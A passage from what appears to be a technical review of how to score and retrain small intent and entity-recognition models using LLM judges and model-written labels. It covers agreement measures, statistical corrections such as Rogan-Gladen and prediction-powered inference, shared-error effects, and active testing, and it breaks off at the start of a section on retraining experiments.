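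Matching gets harder when an answer contains more or less than the reference. Ho and colleagues found that even their best judge's verdicts correlated with human ones at only 0.35 on 72 answers about occupations, compared with 0.90 on numbers. In one case the reference was "actor" and the model listed acting along with several other professions. The human annotator marked this wrong, and Qwen marked it right. The same problem arises when a model returns an extra intent alongside the right one, so the team has to decide whether an extra intent is an error before any judge can apply the rule.

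All of this is inferred from other tasks, since no study seems to have compared exact-match verdicts on intents with human ones. A company could make this comparison by showing people a sample of messages with the model's predicted intent, but not the reference intent, and asking whether the system would do what the customer wanted.

### Generated entities

Names leave more room for variation than intents, especially when a language model writes them out. Greif, Griesshaber and Greif (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition*, had two models turn pages from old German city directories into tables of names, occupations and addresses. They scored the results by exact match, which they call strict, and by a fuzzy rule that tolerates small differences in spelling and punctuation. Working from a corrected transcription, GPT-4o had these match rates:

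| Field | Strict | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| First names | 92.1% | 92.8% |
| Surname | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| Occupation | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Address | 16.5% | 89.3% |

One cause was that the models sometimes ended an entry with punctuation that the human reference left out. They may have been following the prompt, which told them to extract everything exactly as written and included a sample answer that ended with a full stop. A retraining loop that used the strict rule would have put five out of six addresses into the failure set, and most of those would have taught the model only to match the reference's punctuation.

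The choice of rule also changed which model scored higher. Over all fields, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 77.5% and GPT-4o 70.4% under the strict rule, but GPT-4o scored 91.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.3% under the fuzzy one.

However, the fuzzy rule can pass real errors, so a match does not show that a human would accept the answer. The rule passes any two strings with a Jaro-Winkler similarity above 0.9. This measure compares the letters of the strings and gives extra weight to the beginning. "Ana Silva" and "Ana Silvia" have a similarity of 0.98, so the rule would accept either name for the other. Partial credit for overlapping entities has a similar weakness. For names, it is safer to remove punctuation from the ends of both strings and then require an exact match.

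Ho and colleagues suggest running exact match first and sending only the failures to a language model. In their tests, this gave almost the same scores as having the language model judge every answer, and it costs less. But the language model can then correct only false fails, because an output that matches a wrong reference passes at the first step and never reaches it.

### Entity labels written by language models

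A better matching rule can't correct a wrong reference, and references written by a language model can differ a lot from human ones. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the same labelling guidelines as their human annotators and ran them on 19 test sets in many languages. They calculated entity F1 between each model's labels and those of the person who had annotated the most documents in the set. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with a mean F1 of 0.497, compared with a mean of 0.741 between two people who labelled the same texts.

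Blevins and colleagues deliberately did not try to improve the prompt. All three models date from 2025, and the other two, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are small, cheap versions. A current model with a better prompt would probably come closer to the human figure, so 0.497 is better treated as a reason to test labels before using them than as a limit on what language models can do.

Some of the disagreement was about how much to label. In one set of English news and Wikipedia sentences, people marked 682 entities and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. Even if the model's labels had included all 682, its precision would have been only 54% and its F1 0.70. Blevins and colleagues think it often labelled phrases that are not names, such as generic references to organisations.

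If a company used these 1,262 labels as its reference, a small model that returned exactly the entities people had marked would have a recall of at most 54%, because it would miss at least 580 of the reference entities. Retraining would teach it to label phrases like "the bank" as organisations.

In Hebrew and Korean, however, all three models marked 30–60% fewer entities than people did. Scored against those references, the same perfect small model would have a precision of at most 40–70%, and retraining on them would teach it to ignore real names. A company that serves customers in several languages can't assume that a labelling model that marks too many entities in one language will do so in another.

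Human labels are more reliable for some types of entity than for others. In the Korean set, the F1 between two annotators' labels was 0.945 for persons but only 0.443 for organisations. One difficulty is that "the White House" can be an organisation in one sentence and a building in another. If people disagree this much, a low score against either person's labels is weak evidence that the model is performing badly, and the labelling guidelines need revising before anyone retrains on the failures.

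Training a language model on human labels does not fully override what it learned earlier. Zhan and colleagues found that 38.2% of the errors Llama 3.1 8B still made on CoNLL-2003 after training on its human labels were wrong entity types. In "Permian cash prices", for example, the benchmark labels "Permian" as miscellaneous because it is used as an adjective, but the model labeled it a location. They suggest that what the model had learned about the word before this training conflicted with the benchmark's rules. Model-written references are likely to contain the same kind of error when a company's label definitions are unusual.

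### Cohen's kappa

When a judge only says right or wrong, the simplest measure of its quality is the share of verdicts on which it agrees with people. This can be misleading if most outputs are right, since a judge that passes everything will also agree with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two judges would agree if each assigned verdicts at random while keeping its overall rate of "right" verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

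Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, built a small program that finds mentions of entities in text without giving them a type. Existing benchmarks label only certain types, so most of the program's output counted as wrong. For a fairer estimate, they had GPT-4.1 mini decide whether each phrase was an entity, and five researchers checked 1,800 of the phrases under the same instructions without seeing its verdicts.

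On 1,200 phrases from MultiNERD, a benchmark of Wikipedia and news text, GPT-4.1 mini agreed with people 91.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.449. The paper does not list the underlying counts, but they follow from these two figures and the reported gap of two percentage points between the acceptance rates:

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini accepted | 1,048 | 63 |
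| GPT-4.1 mini rejected | 39 | 50 |

GPT-4.1 mini accepted 1,111 phrases (92.6%) and people accepted 1,087 (90.6%), so:

observed agreement = (1,048 + 50) ÷ 1,200 = 0.915

expected agreement = 0.926 × 0.906 + 0.074 × 0.094 ≈ 0.846

κ ≈ (0.915 − 0.846) ÷ (1 − 0.846) ≈ 0.45

A program that accepted every phrase would have agreed with people 90.6% of the time, less than one percentage point below GPT-4.1 mini, but its kappa would have been 0. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 63 of the 113 phrases that people had rejected.

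GPT-4.1 mini agreed with people on 78.5% of 600 phrases from GENIA, a set of biomedical abstracts, with a kappa of 0.239. The same calculation implies that people accepted 483 phrases, or 80.5%, so a program that accepted every phrase would have agreed with them more often. Some of the disagreement may be due to human error, because the people were computer scientists judging biomedical terms.

These weaknesses mattered less to Morand and colleagues because they wanted to estimate their program's overall precision. The judge's two kinds of error partly cancelled out, and a statistical correction lowered the MultiNERD estimate only from 92.8% to 90.8%. A retraining loop can't rely on errors cancelling out, because it uses each verdict separately.

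Kappa has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on how many of the outputs are right. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict on 90% of right outputs and on 90% of wrong ones:

| Share of outputs that are right | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.14 |

The judge is equally good in every row. If a team tracks kappa over several rounds of retraining, a decline may mean only that the model has improved. The rates at which the judge passes wrong outputs and fails right ones are more informative, because they don't depend on the share of outputs that are right.

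Kappa also doesn't suit whole entities well. Its formula needs the number of cases in which both sides said "no entity", and a sentence contains a huge number of possible phrases that nobody would consider labelling. Studies like that of Blevins and colleagues therefore report F1 between annotators instead. F1 is the same whichever person's labels serve as the reference, because swapping them only swaps precision and recall.

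### Checking labels and writing them

Language models look much better when they check existing labels. Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, built an NER dataset for Luxembourgish called judgeWEL. They labelled about 75,000 sentences automatically, mostly from Wikipedia links, and used a language model to decide which ones to keep. To choose the model, they had two native speakers make the same decision for 500 sentences and settle their disagreements by discussion:

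| Judge | Agreement, out of 500 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 414 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 405 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 367 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 362 | 0.45 |
| Command A | 349 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 236 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 177 | −0.29 |

GPT-5 probably trails a person by more than the nine-sentence difference between 414 and 405, because the first row compares two people with each other, while the models' rows compare each model with the final human decision. There were only two possible verdicts, so the final decision matched exactly one of the two people in each of their 86 disagreements. If the discussions left the other 414 verdicts unchanged, each person agreed with the final decision on an average of 414 + 43 = 457 sentences, compared with GPT-5's 405. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, because the two people made the final decision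 themselves.

Performance also varied widely by entity type, which the totals do not show. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.99 on sentences without names, but an F1 of zero on sentences with a "miscellaneous" entity, because it kept none of those that people had approved. GPT-OSS-120B also did very well on sentences without names but discarded 52 of the 71 sentences about persons that people wanted to keep. Gemma 3 discarded all 60 sentences without names, apparently because it treated the absence of labels as a mistake.

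A filter like this shapes the test data as well as the training data. The finished judgeWEL test set contains 4,401 entities, only 13 of which are miscellaneous. This is partly because the Wikipedia step had no rule for that type. A model that never recognised a miscellaneous entity would therefore score only slightly lower on this test. Similarly, if a bank's labelling model rejected every fraud report, the bank would have no fraud examples to train on and no test that could reveal the gap. A team should therefore compare the judge with people separately for each label, even if the overall agreement is high.

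Plum and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as a labeller, with and without examples. Its results were inconsistent, and it often marked every word as outside any entity. The cause may have been the output format, which required one tag per word, since recognising wrong labels takes some ability to identify the right ones. Still, a company can't treat good results at checking labels as evidence that the same model can write them.

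No recent study seems to report how well a language model's intent labels agree with those of several people on the same customer messages. Most of the disagreement would probably come from overlapping intents, such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" in BANKING77. To measure this disagreement, a company would need at least two people to label the same messages without seeing the model's answers, because one person's labels can't show how much people disagree with each other.

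### When the model and its reference share mistakes

Because a small model tends to repeat the mistakes of the larger model that labelled its training data, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. In the Luxembourgish test, Plum and colleagues report that GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, gave identical verdicts on all 500 sentences, so both differed from the human decision on the same 95. Scored against GPT-5's verdicts instead of the human ones, GPT-5-mini would have reached 100%, although it matched the human decisions on only 81% of sentences. Complete overlap is surprising even for two models from the same family, and Plum and colleagues do not explain it, so most pairs of models probably share fewer errors.

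A small model can also learn the conventions of whichever model labelled its training data. Morand and colleagues trained a small model on entity labels written by GPT-3.5. It found 88% of the labelled entities on average over 13 benchmarks, but only 42% on one of them, ACE 2005. The human labels in ACE include pronouns and the word "the" in "the president". The GPT-3.5 labels did not cover pronouns, and the model had learned to return just "president". If GPT-3.5 had also written the test labels, much of this gap would have disappeared, and the test would not have revealed that the model was unsuited to a task with different rules.

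Morand and colleagues acknowledge that their program inherits the biases of GPT-3.5, but they did not measure how many of its errors came from those biases. They also found that versions of the program built on very different language models mostly marked the same phrases, and concluded that these models share a common notion of an entity. They may be right, but every version was trained on the same GPT-3.5 labels, which could explain much of the agreement.

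A human reference seems to protect against one form of this problem. Ho and colleagues tested whether language models favour their own answers when they act as judges. They counted the answers that a model accepted when judging its own work but all six other judges rejected. These made up 5.8% of the answers that exact match had marked wrong for Llama 3.1 8B, and less than 1% for three other models. The judges saw a reference answer, which left little room for their own beliefs. When a language model writes the reference, the reference itself reflects those beliefs. The test also can't detect mistakes that several models share, because it counts only answers on which one model disagreed with all the others.

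Using a different kind of model as the reference may reduce the overlap. Zhan and colleagues compared the errors of Llama 3.1 8B with those of BERT-MRC, an older and smaller type of NER model, after both had trained on the human labels in CoNLL-2003:

| Type of error | Share of BERT-MRC's errors | Share of Llama's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an entity | 45.5% | 13.7% |
| Gave the wrong type | 29.0% | 38.2% |
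| Labelled something that is not an entity | 11.1% | 25.2% |

Labels from Llama would probably expose many of the names that BERT-MRC misses. They would also wrongly fail BERT-MRC where it correctly left a phrase unlabelled. But the models differ in this way because both learned from people. If BERT-MRC had trained on Llama's labels instead, it would have learned to label many of the same non-names, and Llama's labels would no longer expose those errors.

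No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured this effect directly for intents or entities. Measuring it would require messages that the small model had not trained on, with human labels, the larger model's labels and the small model's predictions for each. Researchers would take the messages that the small model got wrong according to the human labels and count how often the larger model gave the same wrong answer. If it did so in 60 of 100 cases, a judge that used the larger model's labels would miss 60% of the small model's errors.

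They would also need a second small model trained on human labels, because some messages are hard for every model. If the second model shared only 25 of its 100 errors with the larger model, most of the overlap between the first model's errors and the larger model's would have come from the first model's training. CLINC150 would be a convenient dataset for this, since it already has human labels and a separate test set.

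## Statistical theory of scoring with an imperfect judge

A company that knows how often its judge errs can estimate a model's true accuracy from the judge's pass rate. To learn the judge's error rates, it has to compare some of the judge's verdicts with human labels. Other statistical methods need very few labels or none, but they depend on assumptions that retraining and changes in traffic can easily break.

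### From true accuracy to pass rate

Let θ be the model's true accuracy, *a* the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that it passes. The pass rate is then:

pass rate = a × θ + b × (1 − θ) = b + (a − b) × θ

Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and the model answers 900 of 1,000 messages correctly. The judge passes 855 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is 87.5%, while the true accuracy is 90%.

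The judge also makes changes in accuracy look smaller. The pass rate changes by only *a* − *b* = 0.75 points for each one-point change in true accuracy, so a true fall of 5 points appears as a fall of 3.75. Detecting that fall takes about twice as many messages as it would with a perfect judge. This is usually practical because scoring by program takes few resources.

A change in the judge is harder to deal with because the pass rate alone can't distinguish it from a change in the model. If the judge starts passing only 90% of correct outputs, perhaps because someone updated the larger model that writes the reference labels, the pass rate falls from 87.5% to 83% even though the model hasn't changed. That 4.5-point drop is larger than the one a real 5-point decline in the model would cause.

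*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the accuracy at which the two kinds of error cancel out, *b* ÷ (1 − *a* + *b*). For this judge it is 80%. The judge overstates the accuracy of models below that level and understates it for models above, so an improvement from 60% to 95% would be measured as one from 65% to about 91%. A perfect model would score 95%. If the judge had the same error rates on the failure set, a perfect model would usually fail Pioneer Agent's default threshold of 0.96.

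### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives the true accuracy:

θ = (pass rate − b) ÷ (a − b) = (0.875 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75 = 0.90

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. In the example, the failure set contains 80 wrong answers and 45 correct ones, so 36% of it is false fails. We can use the correction to find that share, but not to identify the 45 records that should stay out of the training data.

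In practice, the company has to estimate *a* and *b* from a labelled sample, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy, where *p* is the pass rate, *n* is the number of outputs scored, and the labelled sample contains *m₁* correct outputs and *m₀* wrong ones:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b) ÷ m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₁] ÷ (a − b)²

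Suppose that people label 400 random outputs, of which 360 are correct and 40 are wrong, and that the judge scores so many others that the first term is negligible. The corrected estimate then has a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, of 1.62 percentage points. This is slightly worse than the 1.50 points the company would get by ignoring the judge and counting the correct outputs among the 400.

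If the model being scored is 90% accurate, a judge that is equally good on correct and wrong outputs would have to be right about 93% of the time for the correction to beat the labels alone. None of the seven language models that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, met their condition for beating human labels. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. In their Chatbot Arena test with GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. Intervals that wide are of little use for detecting a 5-point fall.

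*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1 ÷ (*a* − *b*)², where *a* and *b* are the judge's pass rates on correct and wrong outputs. For a judge that passes 60% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, this factor is 25. If the judge passes both at the same rate, its pass rate no longer depends on the model's accuracy, and the correction formula divides by zero.

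The correction can give impossible results when there are too few human labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the human labels included only three nonexistent items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A company with a good model faces the same problem, because a random sample of its outputs contains few wrong ones. Even with 40 wrong outputs, of which the judge passes eight, the 95% confidence interval for *b* runs from about 10% to 35%.

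No correction helps if the judge never flags a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The corrected defect count was zero or less.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels more efficiently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to combine a small labelled sample with a large number of machine predictions. For a judge, the calculation is:

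estimated accuracy = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled outputs)

Suppose people would accept 90% of a model's outputs, and the judge passes 87.5% of 50,000 unlabelled ones. People then label 400 others and accept 352 of them, or 88%, while the judge passes 344, or 86%. The judge's pass rate is 2 points too low on this sample, so the estimate is 87.5 + 2 = 89.5%. This is closer to the true 90% than the 88% from the labels alone, because the judge's lower pass rate on the sample shows that the sample contained more wrong outputs than usual.

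The uncertainty comes mostly from the difference between the human and automatic verdicts. In the running example, the two differ on 6.5% of outputs, and the variance of the difference is 0.064, compared with 0.09 for the human verdicts. Adding many unlabelled outputs to 400 labelled ones reduces the standard error from 1.50 to about 1.27 points. It would take about 560 labels to get the same standard error from labels alone.

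Giving the judge less weight can make the estimate more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased if both of the judge's pass rates are multiplied by any fixed number λ, and that with the right λ it is never less precise than an estimate from human labels alone. The best λ here is about 0.62, which lowers the standard error to 1.10 points, about the same as using 745 human labels without the judge. If the judge is useless, the best λ is 0 and the estimate depends only on the human labels. A company has to estimate λ from its own data, so it may not get the full gain.

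Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how good the predictions are, because the labelled sample measures the judge's bias directly. But the sample must represent the outputs the company wants to score. If people label only messages that look difficult, the formula corrects the judge's pass rate on all messages by its bias on the difficult ones.

For NER, the method works best for precision, since a judge can assess each entity the model returned. Morand and colleagues used it to correct the precision of their entity finder. The correction lowered precision on GENIA from 92.3% to 87.1%, with a margin of error of 5 points, and was smaller on MultiNERD, where the margin was 2 points. Recall is harder, because people have to read the texts to find the entities the model missed.

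### When the model or the judge changes

Lee and colleagues show that if a company labels one sample and reuses the correction for months, prediction-powered inference is right only while the deployed model's accuracy stays what it was when people labelled the sample, because the method adds a fixed number of points. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased when that accuracy changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

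The following table applies both corrections to the example judge, using labels collected when the true accuracy was 90%:

| Situation | Judge's pass rate | Prediction-powered estimate | Rogan-Gladen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy still 90% | 87.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy falls to 80% | 80% | 82.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy falls to 70% | 72.5% | 75% | 70% |
| Accuracy still 90%, but the judge now passes only 90% of correct outputs | 83% | 85.5% | 84% |

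In the last row both estimates are wrong, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is further off because it divides the judge's 4.5-point change by 0.75.

Lee and colleagues consider constant error rates realistic because evaluators usually keep the same judge and instructions. This assumption is reasonable when a fixed model receives new traffic, but retraining changes which mistakes the model makes. Suppose the model trains on the judge's reference labels and its true accuracy rises to 95%. It has also learned some of the labels' mistakes, so the judge now passes half of its wrong outputs instead of 20%. The pass rate is 92.75%, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates estimates accuracy at 97%.

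A judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of output. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption that these rates are constant as a limitation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that can use different error rates for different groups of outputs. A bank could measure the judge's error rates separately on fraud reports and balance questions, but each group would need its own labels.

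Labeling a new random sample after each retraining is safer. Prediction-powered inference then requires no assumption about what has changed, because both the labels and the judge's verdicts are for the current model's outputs.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited automatic verdicts, *n* human labels are worth at most:

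n ÷ (1 − ρ²)

For the example judge, ρ² is 0.46, which gives the 745 labels above.

They also prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, so each label is worth at most two. A small example suggests why. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000, and a judge that does better than chance gives 20 wrong verdicts. The most informative such judge catches all 20 wrong answers but also fails 20 correct ones. Half of the answers it fails are then correct, ρ² is 0.49, and each human label is worth 1.96 labels.

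A judge that is more accurate than the model doesn't guarantee a larger saving. The example judge is right on 93.5% of outputs and the model on 90%, yet the labels are worth only 1.86 times their number.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A company that uses a large model to judge a small one may start with this advantage, but will lose it as the small model improves on its one narrow task.

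A judge can agree with people at a high rate and still give misleading scores. At 93.5% agreement, a judge whose errors are all false fails understates accuracy by 6.5 points, and one whose errors are all false passes overstates it by 6.5. If a judge makes only false fails on the better of two models and only false passes on the worse one, it could rank them wrongly even when their true accuracies are almost 13 points apart.

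The ranking can even reverse completely. Suppose that each message has one of two possible labels and a large model's reference labels are right on 90% of messages. Two small models get all of these right, and they also get some of the other 10% right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages right where the reference is wrong | 2% | 8% |
| True accuracy | 92% | 98% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 98% | 92% |

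Model B loses points for every error in the reference that it does not repeat. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs when there are two labels and every model correctly answers all the items that the judge answers correctly. The effect is weaker with 30 intents, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. But even on MMLU, which has four possible answers per question, using labels from Llama 3 70B substantially changed the ranking of the ten best models.

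### Rare classes and model-written labels

Overall accuracy can look almost right while the score for a rare class is badly wrong. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem for hospitals that test image-reading AI against labels a language model takes from radiology reports. They generated 10,000 cases at a time and varied how common the disease was and how often the labels were wrong.

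In one simulation, 1,000 patients had the disease and the image-reading model made no mistakes. The language model also found every sick patient, but it labelled 10% of the healthy ones as sick, which added 900 false labels. The image-reading model correctly called those 900 healthy, and the test counted each of them as a missed case:

apparent sensitivity = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 900) = 53%

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a model finds, so the true figure was 100%. The paper's abstract attributes the 53% to a 5% error rate among healthy patients, but that rate would give 69%, and the results section uses 10%.

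Even much better labels can cause a noticeable error. If an image-reading model has a true sensitivity of 95% and wrongly calls 5% of healthy patients sick, labels that are wrong for 1% of the healthy patients lower its apparent sensitivity to about 88%. When Chavoshi and colleagues made the disease common, the problem affected the healthy patients instead, who were then the rare class.

The same calculation applies to a bank where one in 200 messages reports fraud. If the labelling model marks every fraud report correctly but also marks 1% of other messages as fraud, 10,000 messages will have 50 correct fraud labels and about 100 false ones. A small model that makes no mistakes would appear to find only a third of the fraud reports. Retraining the small model on those supposed misses would teach it to raise false alarms.

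The simulated models mostly looked worse than they were because their errors were independent of the labelling model's. Shared errors can make a model look better than it is. Chavoshi and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest apparent sensitivity for an image-reading model with a true sensitivity of 80%, tested against labels that are right for 90% of both sick and healthy patients. If the model and the labels share as few errors as possible, the apparent sensitivity is 62%. If they share as many as possible, the paper gives 81.6%, though its own formula yields 91%. A company whose small model was trained on the labelling model's answers therefore can't assume that its scores are too low.

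### Estimates with few or no human labels

Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's behaviour alone. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reviews several, including one that uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 labelled messages right, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 900 of the 1,000. The team adopts 0.7 as its threshold. If the model's confidence is above 0.7 on 84% of next month's messages, the team estimates an accuracy of 84%, with no new labels. Each model needs its own threshold, so the team would have to set a new one after every retraining. The method also fails when the model is confident and wrong, as may have happened with Pioneer Agent's flight-status questions.

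Other methods compare several models. If two models make independent errors on a question with two possible answers, their accuracies *x* and *y* determine how often they agree:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2x − 1) × (2y − 1)

Three models give three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies if the models do better than chance. For example, if each pair agrees on 82% of messages, each model has an accuracy of 90%. But if each model is wrong on 10% of messages and half of those errors are common to all three, each pair agrees on about 90% of messages. The equations then give an accuracy of 95% instead of 90%, because they treat the shared errors as correct answers.

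Such estimates can make use of a few labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones and the probabilities that several classifiers give to each answer. Its method, SSME, estimates which combinations of probabilities are typical of each class, uses them to estimate how likely each unlabelled example is to belong to each class, and repeats both steps many times. It then scores the classifiers against the inferred labels.

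On average, SSME's estimates had errors 5.1 times smaller than estimates from the labels alone. If error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this is like having about 26 times as many labels. The result is consistent with the limit of Dorner and colleagues, which applies only to unbiased methods. SSME gives up the guarantee of unbiasedness to get a smaller typical error. The baseline is also weak, since 20 labels leave a standard error of almost 7 points at 90% accuracy. SSME may be a good way to choose between models early on, but a company would have trouble knowing when its estimate was wrong.

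Pham and colleagues train a program, MetaEvaluator, to predict a model's accuracy, using a pool of models whose accuracy is known on many artificially altered datasets. For a new model, MetaEvaluator compares summaries of the training data and the new, unlabelled data, and estimates accuracy from the difference. The researchers report accurate estimates for image classification and for turning questions into database queries, but they did not test intents or entities.

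Each method depends on something staying the same:

| Method | Human labels | What has to hold | Example of drift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | A sample of correct and wrong outputs | The judge's error rates stay constant | The model learns the judge's mistakes |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of outputs | The judge's average bias stays constant | Accuracy falls after people label the sample |
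| Confidence threshold | One labelled set per model | Confidence keeps its relation to accuracy | Customers ask about a new product and the model is confidently wrong |
| Agreement between models | None | Models make independent errors | All the models misread a new phrase in the same way |
| SSME | 20 to 100 in the experiments | Labelled and unlabelled data come from the same source | The mix of messages changes after labelling |
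| MetaEvaluator | None for the new data | The change resembles those in its training pool | An unfamiliar kind of message appears |

If the right answers change but customers keep asking the same questions, all of these methods miss the change unless the company collects new labels. Input monitoring has the same limitation.

### What cannot be estimated

*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) proves limits for a related problem, in which labelled test examples exist but the model may have trained on them. For example, Pioneer Agent used the same failure set for training and testing.

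The main proof compares two models that answer every labelled example correctly. On all other inputs, one model is right and the other is wrong. An evaluator who sees only the scores on the labelled examples cannot distinguish them, so an accurate estimate is possible only if a small number of distinct inputs make up nearly all the traffic.

The result also gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose a bank has 1,000 labelled messages that the model may have trained on, and the 1,000 most common messages make up 60% of its traffic. Any estimate of accuracy must then be off by at least 20 points on average for at least one possible model. That is half of the 40% of traffic outside the most common messages.

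When many users send the same messages, a test on messages the model has already seen in training can be valid. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot that many people ask "How much is a monthly pass?" The agency needs to know how the chatbot answers this question even if the exact words were in its training data. But such a test needs more examples as the number of common inputs grows. With fresh labelled examples, the number needed depends only on the desired precision, so a few hundred are enough.

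Unlabelled messages can't fully replace labels. Talwar shows this by supposing that the available labels fit more than one rule for the right answers. A model that follows one of those rules gives the same outputs whether or not its rule is the true one, so nobody could tell which from unlabelled messages, even millions of them. For instance, without labels that settle the boundary between "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" in BANKING77, nobody can calculate how often a model chooses correctly between the two.

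These proofs describe the worst case, and real models are rarely right on every training example and wrong everywhere else. SSME or a confidence threshold could still work on a particular company's data, but its success would depend on assumptions that can't be fully checked with unlabelled data.

### Choosing which messages to label

A company that can afford to label only a few messages might choose the ones where the model is most likely to be wrong. Active testing does this without biasing the result. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts how large the tested model's error will be on each message, and messages with larger predicted errors are more likely to be selected. The final average gives less weight to the messages that were more likely to be selected. Without this weighting, the model would look much worse than it is.

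Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested the method on text classification in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. The surrogate needed only a few labelled examples in its prompt and could be ten times smaller than the tested model. Across their main experiments, the median error of the estimates was 32% lower than with random sampling. They measured log loss, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was.

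Active testing did badly on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, when a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was both the surrogate and the tested model. Berrada and colleagues found wrong labels on 75% of the 45 items with the highest loss, and on 67% of the highest 136. When they removed all 136 from the pool of 10,000, the method worked again.

Berrada and colleagues don't explain the mechanism in detail, but it follows from the weighting. Suppose the model correctly gives a sentence a 99.5% probability of being positive, but the sentence is labeled negative. The surrogate's predicted loss is close to zero, so the sentence is unlikely to be selected and gets a high weight if it is. If the average predicted loss is 0.2, the weight is about 6. The wrong label produces a loss of 5.3, so the sentence contributes about 34 to the total. In a sample of 100,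 it would raise the estimated average loss by 0.34, which is more than the predicted average itself. The estimate is still unbiased with respect to the labels, but it varies widely depending on whether such a sentence is drawn.

A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well on the same data, probably because it was less certain and made the mislabelled sentences more likely to be selected. Accuracy would also be less vulnerable than log loss, because a wrong answer counts for at most 1 before weighting.

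Choosing high-loss items after the labels are known picks out suspicious labels, much as the auditors' programs did. A retraining loop that prioritizes its most confident failures would do the same, and on SST-2 most of the resulting "corrections" would have been wrong. To estimate accuracy, the company needs a random sample, or a record of each message's chance of selection so that it can apply the weights.

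## Experiments on retraining from automatic verdicts

The most direct way to judge a retraining loop is to compare its results with those of a simpler method. Hardly anyone has done this for intents or entities. Atreja and colleagues did it for other language tasks, and further evidence comes from mathematics, image recognition, and data streams such as network traffic.

### AdaptFT-Bench

AdaptFT-Bench simulates a log that gets worse over time. Two of its seven tasks use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with different models. The others cover multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge), trivia (TriviaQA), short programs (HumanEval), and summaries of news (XSum) and chats (SAMSum). A program alters the benchmark questions to imitate messy traffic. Some changes, such as typos, leave the right answer unchanged. Others make an example harmful to learn from. For example, "bought" becomes "didn't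 buy" in a maths problem, but the reference answer still assumes a purchase.

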